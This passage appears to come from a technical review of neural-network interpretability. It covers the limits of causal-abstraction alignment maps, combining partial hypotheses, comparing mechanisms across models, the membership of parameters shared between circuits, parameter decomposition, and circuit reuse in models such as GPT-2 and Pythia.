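The relabelling is reversible, and the relabelled network passes the test. On the base input, *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, so *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0. Changing *B*₁ to 0 while holding *B*₂ fixed means changing *D*₁ to 0 and *D*₂ to 1. The analyst describes this as an intervention on *B*₁, but it also sets *D*₂ directly to the required answer.

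Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They compared rotations with non-linear maps, which are small neural networks. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, rotations aligned the algorithm with the network well in early layers but poorly in the third. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. A non-linear map also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights.

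They repeated this with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and somewhat less accurately with two small trained models that couldn't do the task. In these cases the computation must come largely from the map, since the models hadn't learned it.

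Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. An analyst who uses only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if arbitrary maps are allowed, success is almost no evidence that the network encodes the variables. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's own performance, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. But the maps were sometimes more accurate than the model was on the task, so some of the accuracy may come from the map rather than the network, even when the map is linear.

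*Parasite Features* (2026) describes another way linear maps can go wrong. Suppose one direction in a layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular (−1) or plural (1), and determines the verb. A neuron that affects nothing encodes the subject's gender, −2 for "he" and 2 for "she". An analyst swaps activations along the diagonal between the two directions. With "he" as the base and "she" as the source, the swap adds 2 to both coordinates. The number coordinate changes from −1 to 1, so the verb becomes plural, although both subjects were singular. The experiment would seem to show that gender controls the verb.

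The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they argued that under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of these arguments, and accept its consequence. For them, a network implements an algorithm if some relabelling, however contrived, gives an analyst reliable control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that not every true claim of this kind explains something.

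An explanation should also cover untested cases. Interpreters see a small sample of a network's behaviour, and they usually want to know what it will do on new inputs, after further training or on a task with no sharp boundary. A child who uses the three-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A relabelling that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to support such predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the right restriction on maps will vary with the kind of system and the task.

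Some of Sutter and colleagues' own evidence supports this reply. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, and they describe the construction in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate the point when they write that even flexible networks could not learn the maps. That was true only for the algorithm that copies the first object, where accuracy stayed near 50%. For the other algorithms, the learned maps were nearly perfect on new examples of the kind used in training.

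Generalisation is a useful test only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and nobody has a general rule for how different they need to be. Comparing against an untrained network is a simpler check, and the non-linear maps for the language models fail it.

### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

Many proposed algorithms fit a network only partly, and the resulting score is hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask what it means if 70% of interchange interventions succeed. The algorithm could be mostly right, or it could misrepresent what the network does.

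Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested several hypotheses about each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate. By layer 11, it held only the total. In the layers between, hypotheses such as "this layer contains the sum of two of the numbers" had intermediate accuracy, so the model seems to reach the total in fewer layers for some inputs than for others.

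The hypothesis that a layer contains *X* + *Y* + *Z* was perfectly accurate in every layer, but it amounts only to the claim that something in the layer determines the answer. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) makes the more general point that a bare set of input-output pairs already counts as a causal abstraction with two variables. An interpreter who reports only that some causal abstraction holds has therefore reported very little.

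Pîslar and colleagues deal with partial fit by dividing the inputs among several hypotheses. For example, a combined model might add *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, add *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is between 4 and 6, and have no intermediate step otherwise. They define the combined model's strength as the share of inputs with a non-trivial hypothesis, and its faithfulness as its interchange intervention accuracy. An interpreter can increase one by accepting less of the other, and so should report both.

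In a second task, the model had to evaluate 64 logical expressions. At perfect faithfulness, one combination of hypotheses covered 75% of the expressions, while each of its hypotheses alone covered at most half. Another combination covered 88%. When the required faithfulness was 0.8, the single hypotheses already covered every expression, so combining them did not increase coverage.

However, the procedure divides the inputs according to which interventions succeed. It greedily collects the inputs on which a hypothesis does well, and these need not follow any simple rule. Some of the gain may therefore come from sorting successes from failures. A division fixed in advance would be a harder test, and grouping by similarity could provide it. An analyst could cluster the inputs by their gradients, assign one hypothesis to each cluster and only then run the interventions. If the fit improved,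 the clusters would have predicted something about the mechanism that the analyst had not used to form them.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying the interpretation. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This applies predictive equivalence one level up, because it compares whole families of implementations.

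In practice, they make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in its circuit for the task. They then check whether the network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear map can translate well in both directions. If the two networks share an interpretation, either should be closer about half the time. Each of *n* rounds makes this comparison once for each network. If *s* is the total number of times that a network's own variant is closer, the score is

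$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|,$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the network's own variant always wins.

They first tested this on six transformers they wrote by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The transformers check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two count. From each they generated 100 variants with different weights and architectures. Scores were high between networks with the same interpretation. For different interpretations, scores averaged 0.43 when both networks sort and 0.01 when one sorts and the other counts, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

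The test also gave sensible results for language models. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier work on the models' circuits had found the same division. If this holds more widely, an interpreter could study a small model and apply the conclusions to a large one.

The method still requires some interpretation, because someone has to find the circuit before altering everything outside it. The result also depends on how much the variants differ from the original. If they hardly differ, every network will be closest to its own variants, whatever algorithm the other network runs.

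Sun and Toneva also prove when similar representations are evidence of a shared interpretation. Leaving out small error terms, their upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}.$$

The left side is the distance between the two families of implementations, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' representations. Each κ measures how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. The implementations of a specific interpretation resemble each other, so κ is small and similar representations imply similar interpretations. When κ is large because an interpretation is vague, the bound allows the interpretations to differ widely even if the representations match. With unrestricted alignment maps, almost any circuit would implement any interpretation, so similar representations would not be evidence of a shared algorithm.

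## Parameters shared by several circuits

A weight that serves two circuits is harder to place in a group than a weight that serves one. The post on Fruit of Preterition proposes fractional memberships for such weights. It argues that boundaries between groups should be soft because real boundaries are, citing "a parameter that participates in two circuits" as an example. A network with five weights shows what a fractional membership measures.

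### A weight between two groups

Suppose the network receives two types of input. On type A its output is the product of the first three weights, and on type B it is the product of the last three:

$$y_A=w_1w_2w_3,\qquad y_B=w_3w_4w_5.$$

When all five weights equal 1, the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) on type A and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) on type B. One input of each type gives the matrix below on the left. Dividing each row by its sum turns it into the random walk on the right:

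$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&2&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1/3&1/3&0&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3&0&0\\1/6&1/6&1/3&1/6&1/6\\0&0&1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&0&1/3&1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

The walk's eigenvalues are 1, 0.67, 0, 0 and 0. The largest drop comes after the second, so there are two groups. The second eigenvector is (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives each weight's membership in the first group: 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Weight 3 has a membership of 0.5 in each group. But setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 0 on both types of input, so each circuit needs it as much as any other weight.

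Now take a network in which weight 3 hardly matters:

$$y_A=w_1+w_2+0.1\,w_3,\qquad y_B=0.1\,w_3+w_4+w_5.$$

The gradient for weight 3 is now 0.1 on both types. The second eigenvector is still (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), so its memberships are still 0.5 and 0.5, although setting weight 3 to zero lowers the output only from 2.1 to 2.0.

More generally, if the gradient for weight 3 is *g* on type A and *h* on type B, neither of them negative, and the other gradients stay the same, its membership in the first group is

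$$\frac{g(2+g)}{g(2+g)+h(2+h)}.$$

When *g* = *h*, the result is one half however small the two numbers are, except at zero, where the formula becomes 0/0. Using cosines, as the post suggests, would make the walks for the two networks identical. If raising weight 3 increased the output on one type and decreased it on the other, taking absolute values would also hide that difference.

A membership therefore measures a weight's position between the groups, not how strongly it is involved in either. An analyst could fix this by also reporting the size of the gradient on each type of input, which is 1 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. The requirement that memberships sum to 1 is harder to fix. It suits the molecules for which Deuflhard and Weber developed PCCA+, since a molecule has only one shape at a time. But weight 3 in the first network belongs fully to two circuits, so it would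 naturally have memberships of 1 and 1.

### Grouping the inputs first

The matrix *J*ᵀ*J* is a sum with one term for each input, so a weight that interacts with some weights on one kind of input and with others on another kind is linked to all of them. The post suggests that this mixing may be why the weights of real networks look like a "hairball". Its remedy is to cluster the inputs first, using *JJ*ᵀ, and to call the clusters contexts. The analyst then computes a separate *J*ᵀ*J* from the inputs in each context, groups the weights within each one, and compares the results. Groups that appear in every context would be machinery that the network always runs, while the others would be circuits for particular contexts.

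Suppose there are ten inputs of each type. In the first network, two inputs have an inner product of 3 if they are of the same type and 1 if they are not. The walk on the inputs has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, followed by zeros. The two drops are equal, so even in this simple case the gap doesn't settle whether there are two contexts or one. If the analyst chooses two, the matrices for the contexts, averaged over their inputs, are

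$$G_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After dropping the weights whose rows contain only zeros, the analyst finds one group in each context, {1, 2, 3} for type A and {3, 4, 5} for type B. Weight 3 correctly has a membership of 1 in both. But it would also have a membership of 1 in both contexts of the second network, where it hardly matters. Conditioning on the context removes the limit on the sum of a weight's memberships, but the memberships still don't measure how strongly the weight contributes.

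The post proposes a test of whether the tangle comes from mixing contexts. If it does, each context's matrix should be more modular than the pooled one, with a clearer gap and memberships closer to 0 and 1. If conditioning on context makes no difference, the tangle is a property of the network. The example passes the test because the eigenvalue of 0.67 disappears within each context.

However, the test becomes too easy when the contexts are small. For a network with one output, a context with a single input gives one perfectly clean group whatever the network does. The post advises varying the number of contexts and watching how the groups split and merge. A comparison with random divisions of the same sizes, like the one Xu made for OLMoE, would also help.

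The post also warns that the result is correlational. Weights can be linked in the same way in two contexts without doing the same thing in both. In the first network, for example, we could replace the product on type B with the sum *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅. The gradients stay the same when all the weights equal 1, but weight 3 now scales the output on type A and adds to it on type B. Setting weight 3 to zero changes the output from 1 to 0 on type A and from 3 to 2 on type B. The post recommends ablating each group to check that the damage is limited to that group's context.

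### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition writes the network's weights as a sum of components, so one weight can contribute to several components instead of being assigned whole to a circuit.

The Hopfield network from an earlier section shows how this works, because the formula for its weights already has this form. With four neurons and the stored patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), the weights are

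$$W=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the 16 weights combines contributions from both memories. The weight between neurons 1 and 2 is 0.5, with 0.25 from each pattern. The weight between neurons 1 and 3 is 0 because contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 cancel, so an analyst examining the weights one at a time would think it did nothing. The two patterns' contributions are still easy to separate. When the network is in the state (1, 1, 1, 1), the second pattern's contribution to the weights sends every neuron an input of zero, so removing it changes nothing.

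Nobody knows the components of a trained language model in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, find them by training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), approximates each weight matrix by a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top.$$

They call the terms subcomponents, and allow more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Alongside the subcomponents, they train a function that gives each one a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. If *g* is 0, removing any part of the subcomponent at that position should not change the model's output, and if *g* is 1, all of it has to stay.

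To enforce this, they multiply each subcomponent by a number between *g* and 1 and measure how much the output changes. Training keeps this change small while making the importances as low as it can. Some of the multipliers are random, and an adversary searches for others that change the output the most. This stops training from treating two subcomponents as unimportant just because they cancel each other out. Removing both is harmless, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are active very often, and another keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

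Causal importances don't have to sum to 1 across subcomponents or across inputs. Suppose each weight in the first five-weight network is a separate matrix. Splitting weight 3 into two halves, one for each circuit, would fail, because removing either half would halve the output on both types of input. Weight 3 therefore stays a single subcomponent, with an importance of 1 on both types. In the second network, its importance should be low if the analyst accepts an error of about 5% in the output. Causal importances therefore handle both problems with memberships.

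Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, which they had trained on ordinary text. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use, and on average 205 of these had an importance above zero at any one position. How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on how many stay switched on:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training needed to reach this loss |
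|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss. An account that uses only the clearly important subcomponents therefore describes a model about as good as the original was after 8% of its training. The adversary can also still break the decomposition. It moved the output by 0.83 nats with 20 steps of search and by 25 nats with 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust at that point, although they don't think complete robustness would be desirable.

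When the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000 above. For two methods that break down activations, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The stable count is better evidence for a natural level of detail than the gaps in kernel spectra, because the analyst doesn't choose the final number.

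In the second layer, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one attention head. Each head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend. One query subcomponent was important at 96.7% of positions. Together with one key subcomponent, it directs attention to the most recent tokens. With another key subcomponent, important on 16% of tokens, it directs attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on attention to recent tokens.

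Even after the decomposition, a part can serve two behaviours, but the analyst can now see which other part it works with in each case. Some rank-one parts also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

### How often circuits share components

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share circuit components. This was early evidence against the worry that every task has its own circuit, which would make a full set of circuits no easier to understand than the model. One task was to complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi with the right name. In the other, the model read a list of objects with their colours and had to give the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues identified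 the important heads by swapping heads' activations between inputs and measuring the effect on the answer.

The most important 2% of heads for each task made up 32 heads in total, and the two tasks shared 25 of these (78%). In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word, and late "mover" heads copy a word from the text into the answer. The circuits differ in the middle. For names, three heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, and another late head directly lowers that name's score. For colours, three different heads steer the mover heads toward the relevant object.

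The model got only 49.6% of the colours right. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make this circuit work more like the one for names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the circuit for names, which is much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap alone. But they had picked the two tasks because they expected them to need similar processes, so the 78% overlap is not an estimate for tasks in general. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

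They also say they have no exact way to measure overlap. For example, the three heads that signal which name to ignore count as unshared, even though they were active on the colour task too. There they spread their signal over all the colours, which did slightly more harm than good.

The amount of sharing depends on the size of the parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and larger model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components shared by all six task circuits, of which 14 were whole blocks of neurons and three were attention heads. Two tasks that use different features in the same block share that block even if they have nothing else in common. Circuits made of single neurons had less of this accidental sharing and were much more specific to their tasks, but they were also less stable, since few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

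Circuits for related tasks usually overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. *Circuit Compositions* examined ten operations for editing strings and found that the circuits for similar operations had notable overlap and could partly replace each other. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that produce task-related words. When a task was given in two different styles of prompt, an average of 73% of these heads were the same, and the shared heads produced the same outputs for both. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and when two of them shared a head, its output often differed between the tasks.

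A list of shared components doesn't show that the tasks share a computation. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head might change with the task. It might respond to different facts, or its output might affect later components differently. The shared part can also be trivial. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some heads mattered for both a symbolic task and its natural-language version, but both versions required a yes or no answer, so the heads may only have been handling the answer. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't assume that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

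Heavy sharing is a serious problem for grouping by similarity. As a rough illustration, if we treat each of the 32 heads in GPT-2 Medium as a single parameter with a gradient of 1 on every task that uses it, the walk on the parameters has eigenvalues 1 and 0.12, followed by zeros. The largest drop comes after the first eigenvalue, so using the largest gap to choose the number of groups gives one group instead of separating the two circuits. For two circuits of equal size, the second eigenvalue in this model is the fraction of each circuit that isn't shared, so this method separates them only if that fraction is more than one half.

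Clustering the inputs first wouldn't help here, because the second eigenvalue for the inputs is only 0.07. Real gradients may separate the tasks better, because a head contains many weights and two tasks can use different ones, as the results for single neurons suggest.

### Sorting states instead of parts

Predictive equivalence groups states, so it doesn't have to assign weight 3 to a group. Weight 3 has the same value in every state, so it can't lie on a boundary between them.

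Rosas and colleagues compare a closed coarse level to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the details of the transistors. One processor can run many programs, so a transistor doesn't belong to just one of them. In the four-state chain from an earlier section, the side and the symbol are both closed levels made up of the same four states. The state (left, *a*) belongs fully to "left" and fully to "*a*" because these are classes in two different partitions. In the Hopfield network above, the two overlaps with the stored patterns are separate coarse variables, and both depend on all 16 weights.

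This doesn't help an interpreter who wants to edit or remove part of a network and needs to know what else weight 3 does. Treating the weights themselves as a state doesn't let the interpreter pose that question either. In the first five-weight network, the settings (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 1, 1, 1) are equivalent because they give the same outputs, but this equivalence is between complete settings, not individual weights.

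### Nearly equivalent states

Predictive equivalence also has borderline cases, in which states have nearly the same future. Suppose the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.50 after one history, 0.54 after a second and 0.58 after a third, and an analyst treats two histories as the same if their probabilities differ by at most 0.05. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.08, so they don't match. Like the similarity between keys, near-equivalence is therefore not transitive.

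Neither of the two obvious repairs is good. The analyst could merge all histories connected by a chain of matches, but with enough histories in between, a chain could link 0.50 to 0.98. The analyst could instead cut the range into fixed intervals, but a cut at 0.55 would separate 0.549 from 0.551.

In *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), Still, Crutchfield and Ellison avoid choosing a tolerance by asking whether a distinction is worth its cost in memory. They use the information bottleneck, the trade-off that Schmitt and colleagues later applied to slow modes, but with a summary of the past instead of the present. As before, β weights information about the future against information stored. The solution assigns each history to a label *r* with the probability

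$$P(r\mid\overleftarrow x)\;\propto\;P(r)\,\exp\!\Big(-\beta\,D\big[P(\overrightarrow X\mid\overleftarrow x)\,\big\|\,P(\overrightarrow X\mid r)\big]\Big).$$

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the label's prediction differs from the history's. A history is more likely to get a label with a small *D*, and a larger β strengthens this effect.

If only the next symbol matters, the three histories are hardly worth distinguishing. Remembering which one occurred takes 1.58 bits and provides just 0.0031 bits about the next symbol. Merging the first two reduces the memory needed to 0.92 bits and keeps 0.0023 bits of prediction, about three quarters of the original amount. The best summary merges all three histories until β reaches about 233, where the analyst values one bit of prediction as much as 233 bits of memory. At β = 500 with two labels, the first history gets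 one label about 98% of the time, the third gets the other label equally often, and the second gets each about half the time.

This 0.5 is easier to defend than the one for weight 3, because a history that predicts 0.54 lies between the other two. As β goes to infinity, and with enough labels available, the assignments become definite and the labels become the causal states. Intermediate values of β give a graded series of approximations, so a few labels can describe a continuum of belief states well even though it has no useful exact classes.

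The analyst still has to choose β, and the choice of future matters as much as before. Suppose the probability stays at 0.50, 0.54 or 0.58 for every later symbol. A long enough future would then show which history had occurred, so remembering the history would provide up to 1.58 bits about that future, instead of 0.0031 bits about the next symbol. States that are safe to merge for predicting one step can therefore give very different predictions over a thousand steps.

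An analyst can derive the coarse machine from a more detailed one or estimate it directly from data. Wolpert and colleagues cite work in which deriving it was generally more accurate. If that is also true of neural networks, an interpreter who accepts some error still has to do the hard work of estimating a detailed model first.

### Disjoint cells and a change of basis

Causal abstraction allows circuits to share weights. An alignment groups network variables into sets called cells, which can't overlap, but these variables are neurons and other activations. Weights are part of the rules that connect the variables, so two variables can depend on the same weight. A neuron that helps to represent two things does pose a problem, because it can't belong to two cells.

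Geiger and colleagues solve it by changing the coordinates before drawing the cells. In one of their examples, a network has to output 1 if its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, and otherwise 0. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1=0.94\,x_1+0.34\,x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2.$$

Both neurons depend on both inputs, so neither can serve as the cell for *x*₁. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, giving *x*₁ its source value should change the output to 1. But replacing only the first neuron's value gives the activations (0.94, 0.94), which don't correspond to any input, and the output stays at 0. If the analyst first rotates the activations back, the new coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Replacing the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and the output is 1. The cells are disjoint in the new coordinates, although every neuron contributes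 to both.

A rotation can't separate two variables that share a single number. For example, a neuron with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 could store two yes-or-no answers. The definition also allows non-linear changes of coordinates, such as relabelling the four values as pairs of answers. Geiger and colleagues want to allow these changes because researchers have found representations in simple recurrent networks that linear methods can't find. Researchers need to check such a separation, like any other non-linear alignment, on new inputs and against untrained networks.

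The rule against overlap also applies only within one alignment, so an algorithm for names and another for colours can each have a variable that corresponds to the same mover heads in GPT-2 Medium. To use a single algorithm for both tasks, an interpreter has to either match the mover heads to one variable, such as "the word to copy", or find separate directions in their activations for names and for colours.
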